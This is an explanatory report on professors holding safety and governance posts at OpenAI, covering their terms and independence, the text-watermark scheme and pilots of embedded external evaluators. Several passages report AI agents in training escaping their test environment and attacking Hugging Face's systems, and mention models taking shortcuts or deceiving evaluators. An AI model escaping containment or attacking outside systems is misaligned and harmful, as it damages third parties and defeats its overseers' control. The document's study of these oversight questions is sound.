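# Professors in safety and governance posts at AI companies: Scott Aaronson, Boaz Barak and Zico Kolter at OpenAI

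## The three professors and the posts they took

Scott Aaronson, Boaz Barak and Zico Kolter are computer science professors who have each taken a post at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, while keeping their university chairs. Aaronson, of the University of Texas at Austin, joined in 2022 to do safety research for a year and stayed for two. Barak, of Harvard, has worked there since about the beginning of 2024 on alignment, which is research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Kolter, of Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and chairs the board's safety committee. Supporters of such appointments hope they bring independent judgement into the company, while critics suspect the company mainly gains a respected name. The terms of the three posts are quite different, in ways that bear on which view is closer to the truth.

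OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, since a restructuring in October 2025 the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation, and its board appoints every director of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time. (A PBC, or public benefit corporation, has a legal duty to pursue a stated mission as well as profit.) At the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of the company's shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The company filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

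### Scott Aaronson

Aaronson works on quantum computing and on computational complexity, the theory of how much time and memory a computer needs to solve a given kind of problem. He had followed the debate about AI risk for some fifteen years but kept his distance from it. Several readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He treated the question as an amusing hypothetical and replied that money was not the main thing. He would need a technical question, even a small one, that he had some hope of answering and an unusual angle on. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, read the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious.

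Aaronson set out most of the terms in *OpenAI!*, the June 2022 blog post announcing his move. He took academic leave and planned to return to full-time teaching after one year. For family reasons, he would work mostly from home in Texas and travel to San Francisco from time to time. He kept 30% of his time for the university's Quantum Information Center and for his own students and postdocs. He gave up that year's course on quantum information, and told one disappointed reader that the students counting on it had given him more pause than anything else. He also signed a non-disclosure agreement. He wrote that readers should expect no proprietary information from him, but that he would go on blogging his general thoughts about AI safety.

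The brief was very open. OpenAI wanted him to think about the theoretical foundations of safety and alignment, and a week before he started he did not yet know what he would work on. He named three possibilities:

- a theory of learning in dangerous environments, where a single wrong query might kill the learner;
- an account of what it means to explain a neural network's output, and of how hard such explanations are to compute;
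- methods by which a weaker agent could check the behaviour of a stronger one.

In his last months at OpenAI, Aaronson most wanted to finish his text watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's word choices that shows the text came from that model.

In November 2023, within days of the board's brief dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Aaronson wrote in *Updates!* that his current contract would expire the following summer. *Openness on OpenAI*, his post of May 2024, described the job as a two-year leave with the same end date. By then, Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had both resigned. They had recruited Aaronson and then been his bosses on the Superalignment team, which researched how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI was dividing the team among other groups.

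In the comments under that post, a reader raised press reports that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign restrictive agreements or forfeit their equity in the company. Aaronson answered that he had no equity because he was a temporary contractor. When asked about a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise a company in public, he replied that as far as he knew he was not under one, nor under any non-disclosure agreement whose existence he had to keep secret. That answer is compatible with the ordinary confidentiality promise he made in 2022, which he disclosed at the time. He wrote that he was open to further sabbaticals or consulting of the same kind, but expected always to be an academic first.

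### Boaz Barak

Barak comes from the same field as Aaronson. His earlier work was on complexity and cryptography, and he has more recently focused on the foundations of machine learning. He was also a researcher at Microsoft from 2010 to 2016. His move to OpenAI is harder to date than Aaronson's because he didn't publish a similar list of terms. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Barak, 2025) gives January 2024 as the start and lists the job under "extended visits", next to a visiting professorship in Israel. But Aaronson was already calling him an OpenAI colleague in November 2023, so Barak had presumably agreed to join, or begun in some capacity, by then.

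Whether Harvard formally put Barak on leave is uncertain. The word "leave" does not appear in his CV, which he last revised in April 2025. The CV lists a Harvard course in autumn 2023 and none after that, which would fit a leave of three terms, but the gap could have other causes.

According to Barak's home page, since autumn 2025 he has split his time between Harvard, where he is Catalyst Professor, and OpenAI. He does not give the proportions. At Harvard he taught a course on AI safety in autumn 2025 and another in autumn 2026, and he has been posting the lecture notes from the second on his blog (Barak 2026). The guest speakers in October 2026 included the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, and John Schulman, whom Aaronson had named in 2022 as one of his future colleagues at OpenAI. The engineering school's staff page, Harvard SEAS's *Boaz Barak*, also lists him as co-director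 of undergraduate studies in the spring. He has cut back on supervision, and writes on his home page that he is not looking for students or postdocs to advise on his own, though he might share them with a colleague.

Barak is a "member of the technical staff" at OpenAI, a title that many AI companies give to researchers and engineers of all ranks. His short biography describes the work as AI alignment and safety. His CV includes papers with OpenAI co-authors from his first year or so there. One of them, *Deliberative Alignment*, presents a training method that teaches a model the text of safety rules and has it reason about them before it answers. He therefore works with OpenAI's staff on the company's own methods, which Aaronson's more detached, theoretical role did not require. He also writes publicly about AI under his own name.

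### Zico Kolter

Unlike Aaronson and Barak, Kolter sits on the body that supervises OpenAI's management. OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment to the board on 8 August 2024 and presented him as a technical expert among directors drawn mostly from business, law and government. He studies the robustness of machine learning systems, meaning how well they hold up when someone tries to make them fail. In 2023 his team showed that an automated search could find ways past the safeguards of large language models.

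Kolter joined the board's Safety and Security Committee at the same time. OpenAI had formed the committee that May, and Altman, the chief executive, was still a member, so he was helping to review his own company's safety decisions. In September 2024 Kolter became the chair and Altman left. The committee can hold back the release of a model.

Some of Kolter's terms appear in public filings, unlike Aaronson's and Barak's. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists his time as an average of five hours a week, the same as for the other outside directors, and his pay as $53,494. He served for a little under five months of that year, so his annual rate was about $134,000, close to the $140,000 that Bret Taylor, the board's chair, received for the full year. All of Kolter's pay came from "related organizations", the tax form's term for entities tied to the nonprofit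 by control, rather than from the nonprofit itself, so the commercial side of OpenAI probably pays the man who oversees its safety. Companies normally pay their own directors, but the source of his pay is relevant to judging his independence.

The 2025 restructuring changed Kolter's position again. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to it, and both attached conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group PBC. Kolter can observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees and receives the information its directors regularly receive, but he has no vote. Every other Foundation director at the time also took a seat on the company's board, so apart from Kolter, the people who were supposed to check the company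 were also its directors.

Both states wanted at least one more director who, like Kolter, did not serve on both boards. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives a deadline of one year. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group critical of the restructuring, complained in its *Update* (2026) that OpenAI had not yet named anyone and had instead added two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on AI testing. He joins Kolter's committee and, like Kolter, only observes the company's board. Christiano was once an undergraduate student of Aaronson's at MIT, and Aaronson credits him with bringing ideas from complexity theory into AI safety.

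Kolter's own biography still describes him as head of Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department and lists posts at two other companies.

### The terms compared

| | Aaronson | Barak | Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | June 2022 to summer 2024 (scheduled end) | January 2024 to the present, by his CV | August 2024 to the present |
| Role | Contract researcher on the theory of AI safety | Member of the technical staff, alignment and safety | Director of the nonprofit, chair of its Safety and Security Committee |
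| Who can end it | OpenAI, at the latest by letting the contract lapse | OpenAI, as with any staff job | Not the company's board; OpenAI's outline of its structure covers the removal of company directors only |
| Kept at the university | Chair, research centre, students and postdocs (30% of his time) | Chair, an autumn course, a share in running undergraduate studies | Chair and headship of the department |
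| Pay and shares | No shares; no salary figure in his announcement | No figures on his home page | $53,494 for part of 2024; the tax return's pay table does not cover shareholdings |
| Confidentiality | Non-disclosure agreement; no non-disparagement agreement that he knew of | No terms on his home page | No terms in OpenAI's announcement |

Independence here means being able to judge, speak and act against the company's interest without serious personal consequences. University chairs help all three men do this, because none of them needs OpenAI for a career. Aaronson was probably the freest to speak out, because he had a fixed date of return and no shares to lose, but he had no authority over anything the company did. Barak reports to the management whose products he works on, and because his job is open-ended, he has more to lose in a quarrel than someone whose contract is about to expire.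 Kolter is the only one of the three with formal power over the company, and he spends a few hours a week exercising it.

Pay, shares or loyalty can also create a conflict of interest, a second interest that could sway professional judgement. OpenAI's nonprofit reported in its 2024 tax return that it had a written policy on conflicts, required directors to disclose their interests every year and monitored compliance. The agreement with California requires "robust" policies of this kind across the whole enterprise.

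The universities also have an interest in these appointments, which reflect well on them but take professors' time from students. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee* reads as a celebration. It repeats, almost word for word, OpenAI's line that Kolter's expertise makes him "an invaluable technical director", and does not address how the university would handle his time or any conflict between his roles.

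### Aleksander Madry

Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist at MIT, also took a safety post at OpenAI, where he led the preparedness team, which tests whether new models are becoming capable of catastrophic harm. His case shows how quickly management can change a staff post. In July 2024, the company moved him to other work and gave the team to two colleagues, which Altman presented as part of "unifying our safety work" (Kaur, 2024, *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports*). Madry stayed for almost two more years and resigned in May 2026. In October he announced that he was returning to work with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, according to La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026).

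## The case for such posts and the case against them

Arguments about these appointments often mix up two claims: that the professor stays independent of the company, and that the company gains legitimacy. Legitimacy here means the trust that comes from being associated with respected people, whether or not they influence the company. Both claims can be true, and they may even reinforce each other, since a professor known for speaking his mind improves a company's image more than a known loyalist would. So a blunt blog post by Aaronson or Barak would not refute the critics, and proof that OpenAI benefits from Kolter's name would not show that he had become less willing to challenge the company.

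Some people think outside experts should take these posts. Others think experts should refuse them or leave, because the company benefits whatever they do. Still others would rather have outside organisations inspect the company without joining it.

### Reasons to go in

Supporters of these posts point out that OpenAI privately trains its models and decides when to release them, so outsiders can usually test only a finished or nearly finished product. Some safety work also has no effect unless the company adopts it. Aaronson's text watermark, for instance, works only if OpenAI changes how its models choose words.

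Supporters also think the work needs academic expertise. When Aaronson met AI safety researchers in 2022, he found them keener on complexity theory than he was. They wanted to know whether theorems such as IP = PSPACE could help people verify the behaviour of a powerful AI. This theorem shows that a checker with modest computing power can confirm the answers to extremely hard problems by questioning a far more powerful prover that it does not trust. People checking a powerful AI would be in a similar position. Christiano and two colleagues had already drawn on this similarity in *AI safety via debate* (2018), which proposes a training method in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. Aaronson's answer to whether the theorems themselves could help was "maybe, on some level", and he thought it would take more work.

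Tenure should also make it easier for professors to refuse an instruction or resign, since they can return to a university chair, but independence requires more than being able to leave easily. People without chairs resign too. Joe Benton left Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, in August 2026 and is joining METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he explained that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. The public learns little from a resignation, however, if a confidentiality agreement keeps the person from explaining it.

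None of this dispels the suspicion that a company hires a famous professor mainly to say it has one. Aaronson faced that suspicion almost at once, and in an update to his announcement dated 18 June 2022, he wrote that he couldn't prove readers shouldn't worry about it and that his work would have to speak for itself. In OpenAI's favour, he offered his impression that its staff had discussed the problems with him in detail and with open minds, much as they would if they believed what they said about safety. He wouldn't have joined otherwise. Readers couldn't check that impression, but they could judge his work if OpenAI let him publish it, and they could see whether the company used it.

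Other critics mocked Aaronson for waiting until AI safety had become respectable. He admitted they were right, but argued that the best time to join a fringe subject is when one can see how it could enter the scientific mainstream. He acknowledged that this argument might be self-serving.

Paul Christiano made a more guarded case for joining when he became a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. He came from a government institute, not a university, but a professor could give the same reasons. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, stressing that these figures were rough. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could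 reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He thinks a developer can do a great deal alone by improving its safeguards, slowing down where necessary, sharing evidence about the risks and working towards common standards.

Christiano also tried to limit what OpenAI could gain from his name. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices in particular, and that the rest of the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This is probably the best position someone in such a post can take, but he can't enforce it. OpenAI can still point to his presence on the board, and many people who hear of the appointment will never see the statement. His standard also makes it harder to argue for joining, because if outsiders should trust only what they can verify, a well-meaning insider gives them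 no reason to trust the company until they can see something change.

### What the company gains

According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company's restructuring, the timing of Christiano's appointment looked like a "PR move". OpenAI named him during an uproar over its safety practices. AI agents that it was training had escaped from their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the story had made headlines in July.

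The website also points out that the appointment came about six weeks before California's deadline for adding the required extra director. But the deadline weakens the charge somewhat, because OpenAI had to appoint somebody by late October anyway. A man who publicly puts the risk of disaster at 15% is also not an obvious choice for a company that wants praise, though his name might reassure worried people more than almost anyone else's.

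The concern about borrowed credibility predates ChatGPT. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, written in 2020, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of academic research with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. They argued that such funding lets a company present itself as socially responsible, influence universities' events and decisions, steer the questions scientists ask, and find sympathetic academics whom it can promote.

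In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee, attributed the celebrated advances in AI mainly to data and computing power that a few companies controlled. Academics who wanted to work on that kind of AI therefore depended on those companies, which could shape the field without telling any researcher what to conclude. Both works predate OpenAI's three appointments and deal with money and resources more than with board seats.

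*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) discusses the tobacco comparison and adds an example from AI policy. Seventeen people signed a 2024 proposal for how governments should use evidence in AI policy. Five of them, including Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of firms such as Databricks and World Labs, had positions with companies that the proposal did not disclose. A policymaker who knew this might have read the proposal differently.

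Researchers have also tried to measure how common such ties are, although one of the more detailed counts covers social media research, not AI. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) compares what published papers disclosed with what public data showed about their authors:

- About 20% of the papers had a link to industry that a reader could identify from the paper itself, whether from the affiliations, the competing-interest statement or the acknowledgments.
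- Public data revealed ties that the authors could have disclosed for about 49% of the papers.
- Among 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% nevertheless had such ties.

The ties consisted of employment, collaboration and funding. On average, papers with industry connections had about twice the impact of independent ones.

For AI itself, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) traces funding and citations at the field's top conferences. Industry-funded papers received more citations than other papers. They also increasingly cited other industry-funded work and made less use of research without such funding. This fits Whittaker's argument, since a company could influence what a whole field pays attention to without interfering with any one author.

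Figures like these make it more plausible that industry shapes the field, but they can't show whether ties to OpenAI have biased Aaronson, Barak or Kolter. They are averages over many people and many kinds of tie, and paying for a study is different from employing its author or putting him on a board. Companies may also seek out researchers who are already influential, in which case the tie did not cause their influence. All three posts at OpenAI are public knowledge, so concealment is not the problem there.

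Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, objects to working inside on other grounds. In October 2026 he addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflict with the goal of releasing the next model. He said that chief executives face pressure from shareholders, profits and competitors, and that they do not act like leaders who believe they have a choice.

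Bengio doubts that even sincere safety work inside the companies does enough, though he doesn't accuse them of hiring safety staff for show. A professor's independence would not remove that doubt, because a professor who is entirely free to speak can still work for a company that will not slow down.

He also described a threat to independence from the researcher's own motives. For years, he wrote, he played down his colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. Tenure does not protect against this kind of motivated reasoning, and a professor who engages in it may sincerely say that nobody has ever pressured him.

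Supporters of taking these posts could reply that if safety-minded people leave, the companies will carry on with staff who care less. Bengio answers that those people could do more elsewhere. He has an interest in saying so, because he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he asked readers to join that effort. By his account, Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. People can now leave OpenAI without giving up well-funded technical work, although they would no longer see what happens inside the company.

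### Inspecting the company from outside

If the objection is to professors joining a company, the company could instead let outside organisations test its models or investigate its incidents. Until recently, these external evaluators often tested a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems work against their developers' intentions, considers this too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of the Hugging Face attack, where the problem arose much earlier in development, so testing a final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can inspect by questioning a model. Apollo proposes placing evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees.

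Anthropic and OpenAI both promised something like this in September 2026. Altman made OpenAI's pledge on 12 September, after Anthropic's, and spoke of "employee-like access". Within a week, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, published a letter setting out conditions, with the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among the signatories. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the coalition wanted evaluators to have the same access as a company's own assessors, a direct line to its board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation.

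OpenAI announced a pilot on 16 November, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their tasks differ a good deal. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within the access agreed. Goodfire is to study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

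*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, sets out the terms of a six-week project, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also see the models' raw reasoning, selected tests and a large number of past transcripts. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether they get any further access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. But Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, controls its own report and will publish which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

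Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits in public an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

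Several researchers objected that this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

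Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him and two other safety employees. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale researchers had warned that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

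Anthropic's programme for independent evaluators suggests that OpenAI could have offered more. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Barak would fail that test because he is on OpenAI's staff, and Kolter might, because his pay probably comes from OpenAI's commercial side.

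Even OpenAI's narrower pilot lets the evaluators say publicly what the company kept from them, a right that the professors' public terms don't mention. But evaluators can only report a danger and have no authority to stop a release, so they are more of an alternative to professors on the staff than to Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce will therefore give its unredacted findings to the committee, and can also appeal to it when OpenAI refuses access.

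Much of the disagreement depends on facts about the three posts. If Aaronson and Barak could criticise OpenAI in public while working there, and the company used their work, Bengio's advice to leave looks less persuasive, at least for people on similar terms. If Kolter's committee can't hold back a model that OpenAI's management wants to release, the company has gained a respected name without giving up control over its releases.

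## Whether professors on the staff can speak freely and see their work used

### Aaronson's account of OpenAI

Aaronson wrote openly about OpenAI while he worked there, and most of what he wrote was favourable. In his May 2024 post, days after Leike resigned, he reported that in two years he had never found a "smoke-filled room" where people laughed at outsiders for taking safety seriously. The leaders and engineers he met struck him as smart and earnest about the mission. He admitted that he had mostly dealt with people who cared about safety, and thought it fair to ask whether good intentions could survive bad incentives. He never wanted a job that required him to speak for an organisation, censor himself about the central problems he worked on, or sign a non-disparagement agreement. He had no shares to lose and knew of no such agreement binding him.

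Several readers thought Aaronson's testimony was worth very little. John Schilling replied that if such a room existed, nobody would have let Aaronson in unless he promised never to mention it. Seth Finkelstein made a similar point, and added that decent people can do bad things when an organisation's structure rewards them for it. Aaronson answered that he had only reported what he saw and had not ruled out such a room. He thought the simplest explanation was that nearly everyone at OpenAI believed in the mission, though to different extents and with very different ideas of what it required. He found critics most persuasive when they accepted that the staff meant well but argued that good intentions might not be enough.

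A reader using the name hnau wrote that technology companies often keep projects going to please distinguished technical staff, and that engineers call these "science projects". The reader suggested that Aaronson's own work might be one if he couldn't spot another at OpenAI. Aaronson did not reply to that comment.

The exchange shows that he could discuss a crisis at OpenAI on his own blog and give the company's harshest critics space there. It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would have treated serious criticism from him, because he offered little. He did say that anyone who takes AI catastrophe seriously could reasonably hold OpenAI to extraordinarily high ethical standards and criticise it for falling short, but he thought it did very well by the standards of ordinary companies.

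### The text watermark

Aaronson's watermark is a better test of hnau's suggestion, because OpenAI had to decide whether to put it into a product. He worked out the scheme in autumn 2022, and as far as he knows it was the first proposal for watermarking the output of large language models.

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every candidate a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme replaces the random pick with a calculation that uses a secret key. The calculation gives each candidate i a number r_i between 0 and 1, based on the key, the candidate and the few words before it. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. The model then picks the candidate with the largest r_i^(1/p_i), where p_i is the candidate's probability.

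Suppose the model has written "The soup was" and is choosing between two words:

| | "hot" | "cold" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, p | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Number from the key, r | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Score, r^(1/p) | about 0.20 | about 0.41 |

The model writes "cold", although "hot" was three times as likely. But over many choices, the words keep their original frequencies. "Cold" wins only when its r is greater than the cube root of the r for "hot". The cube root of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages three quarters, so "cold" wins one time in four, which matches its probability. The same holds for any number of candidates. A reader therefore shouldn't notice any loss of quality, because the model was going to choose at random anyway.

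Anyone with the key can recalculate r for each word of a finished text without knowing the prompt or the model's probabilities. The detector then adds up ln(1/(1−r)), which grows quickly as r approaches 1. "Cold" adds about 1.61 to the total, whereas "hot" would have added 0.36. Text written without the key averages 1 per word, while watermarked choices with these probabilities average about 1.42. After 400 such choices, the total would be around 567, compared with about 400 for ordinary text, give or take 20 or so that is typically due to chance. But a word that the model was almost certain to write, such as "4" after "2 + 2 =", provides almost no evidence of the watermark. Short or very predictable texts are therefore hard to identify.

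Hendrik Kirchner, a colleague at OpenAI, built and tested a watermarking prototype. By May 2024, Aaronson had reported that the tests confirmed the theory and that nobody could tell watermarked text from ordinary output. He acknowledged that watermarking had never been a great fit for the Superalignment team, because it does not directly prevent a catastrophe. He valued it partly as a test of whether AI companies could coordinate on a popular safety measure that might put any one of them at a disadvantage.

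OpenAI did not release the watermark. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing internal documents, that it was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had produced enough new text. The Journal also reported that in an OpenAI survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival product did not. OpenAI said publicly that the method was technically promising, but that people could get round it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or adding a special character between words and then deleting it. The company also worried about stigmatising people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language.

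The technical objection is serious. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, a blog post of August 2026, Aaronson concedes that the removal tricks work and calls them the main technical drawback of schemes like his. He also cites a theoretical result by Barak and co-authors suggesting that, under plausible assumptions, no watermark for language models can be completely foolproof. A watermark could still catch people who don't bother to remove it, probably including many students. Aaronson says OpenAI's leadership worried mostly about the product, particularly that customers would dislike the watermark and move to a competitor without one. He is an interested party, but the survey gives his account some support.

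That commercial fear also had some basis. When Anthropic announced in 2026 that it was watermarking its Claude models' output, John Gruber, a prominent blogger who writes about Apple, attacked the watermark as a perversion of writing. Aaronson replied that Gruber had misunderstood how models choose words, but customers with the same misunderstanding could still leave.

Other companies went ahead with watermarking. Google DeepMind put a very similar scheme, SynthID, into its Gemini text models but tightly restricted who could check for the mark, so it was of little use to the academics who had been begging Aaronson for a way to catch cheating. Anthropic based its version on SynthID, credited Aaronson, and said it would let anyone check a text, though it was still building the tool. It apparently adopted the watermark to comply with European Union rules. Aaronson had earlier hoped that California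 would require every company to watermark its output, but the state exempted text. He wrote in August that OpenAI, too, was suggesting it would follow.

Aaronson's work was used, but his position inside OpenAI seems to have had little to do with it. The post gave him a problem to work on and a colleague who could build the prototype, but not enough influence to overcome a commercial objection. Regulation later did more to change the companies' incentives. His freedom to talk was probably more useful than his position. He never published a paper on the scheme, which he regrets, but he gave many talks about it while OpenAI was holding it back, including one at Anthropic.

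In 2024 Aaronson planned to recruit students interested in the overlap between theoretical computer science and AI safety, and to apply for grants. He has since set up a group on the subject at his own university, the University of Texas, with a $1.65 million grant. The group may be the most lasting result of his leave, and it doesn't depend on OpenAI's product decisions.

### Barak's research and public statements

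Barak's research has made its way into OpenAI's products more easily. The company trained its o-series reasoning models with deliberative alignment, a method he helped develop. He has also worked on "confessions", in which a model answers a request and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the report only for honesty, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it took shortcuts. In January 2026, OpenAI's alignment blog published *Why we are excited about confession!*, a post about the method that Barak co-wrote. Unlike the watermark, neither method would cause the company an obvious commercial loss. A model that follows rules more reliably is also a better product, so OpenAI's use of this work shows that Barak is useful to the company, but not that he could get it to act against its interests.

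At Harvard, Barak has given critics of OpenAI a hearing. He asked for public suggestions before first teaching his AI safety course in autumn 2025, and posted some lessons from it that September. His listed speakers for September 2026 include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has become one of the company's best-known critics.

His sharpest public criticism has been of other companies. After xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts in 2025, he called the company's approach to safety "completely irresponsible" and complained that it had published no information about tests for dangerous capabilities. He said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, which reported the remarks, described him as on leave from Harvard at the time.

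Barak has been politer about Anthropic. In January 2026 he published an essay on Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the character and values it wants the model to have. He returned to the subject in July in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He praised the constitution's section on preventing a few people from seizing power and said he shared its intention, but he thought that relying on a model's character for this was "doomed to fail". He argued that a model often lacks the context to recognise a power grab, and he does not want AI systems deciding for themselves when to leak secrets. He would rather give courts, legislators, journalists and the public strong AI tools for oversight. The argument is substantive, but an OpenAI employee risks very little by disagreeing with a rival's method.

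OpenAI's contract with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, was a harder test. OpenAI announced the deal on 28 February 2026, while Anthropic was in a public dispute with the department. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes terms added on 2 March, which rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from commercial sources. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement.

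The next day Barak published *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), labelled as his own opinion. He wrote that he would prefer AI companies to work on science, healthcare and education before anything related to weapons or spying, and that if somebody had to do such work, "I'd prefer it not to be my own company". He wished the deal had happened under different circumstances, and called the government's threat to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk "terrible". But he defended the terms, which he thought gave OpenAI a chance to build safeguards against mass surveillance and to treat it as a catastrophic risk, like bioweapons. He said it was too soon to declare victory.

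In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader argued that a shared understanding with the department was worth little unless OpenAI could enforce the contract in court. Barak thought a court case highly unlikely, but expected that a case over mass surveillance would at least expose the surveillance. Another reader pointed out that surveillance might look like ordinary data analysis, and Barak agreed that detecting it would take different methods from those used for biology or hacking. Asked whether he had read the full contract, he did not say. He also wrote that he would not describe himself as "OK" with OpenAI's models assisting a war, but that he saw a government using them to stay in power indefinitely as a different matter.

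The essay is the clearest public disagreement with OpenAI among Barak's posts from 2026. The disagreement is limited, since he regretted that the company took the work but then defended how it was doing it. He has been more protective of its safety culture. In an undated comment, apparently from before the Hugging Face attack, Barak wrote that safety and alignment staff at OpenAI did not feel disempowered, whatever it looked like from outside. He acknowledged his bias, declined to defend the claim, and hoped the company would show improvement "with deeds rather than words".

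By late November 2026, his blog had no post about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees the month before. He may have commented on X, where he also writes, or objected privately. He may not know enough to judge, or may agree with the company. The public record doesn't show whether he held back an objection, so the missing post is weak evidence that OpenAI constrains him. His essay on the contract is also only partial evidence that it doesn't.

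### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and later spoke of a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI gave no details and did not link the dismissals to the investigation.

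The three gave different accounts of their firings. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, one of the outside groups investigating the attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

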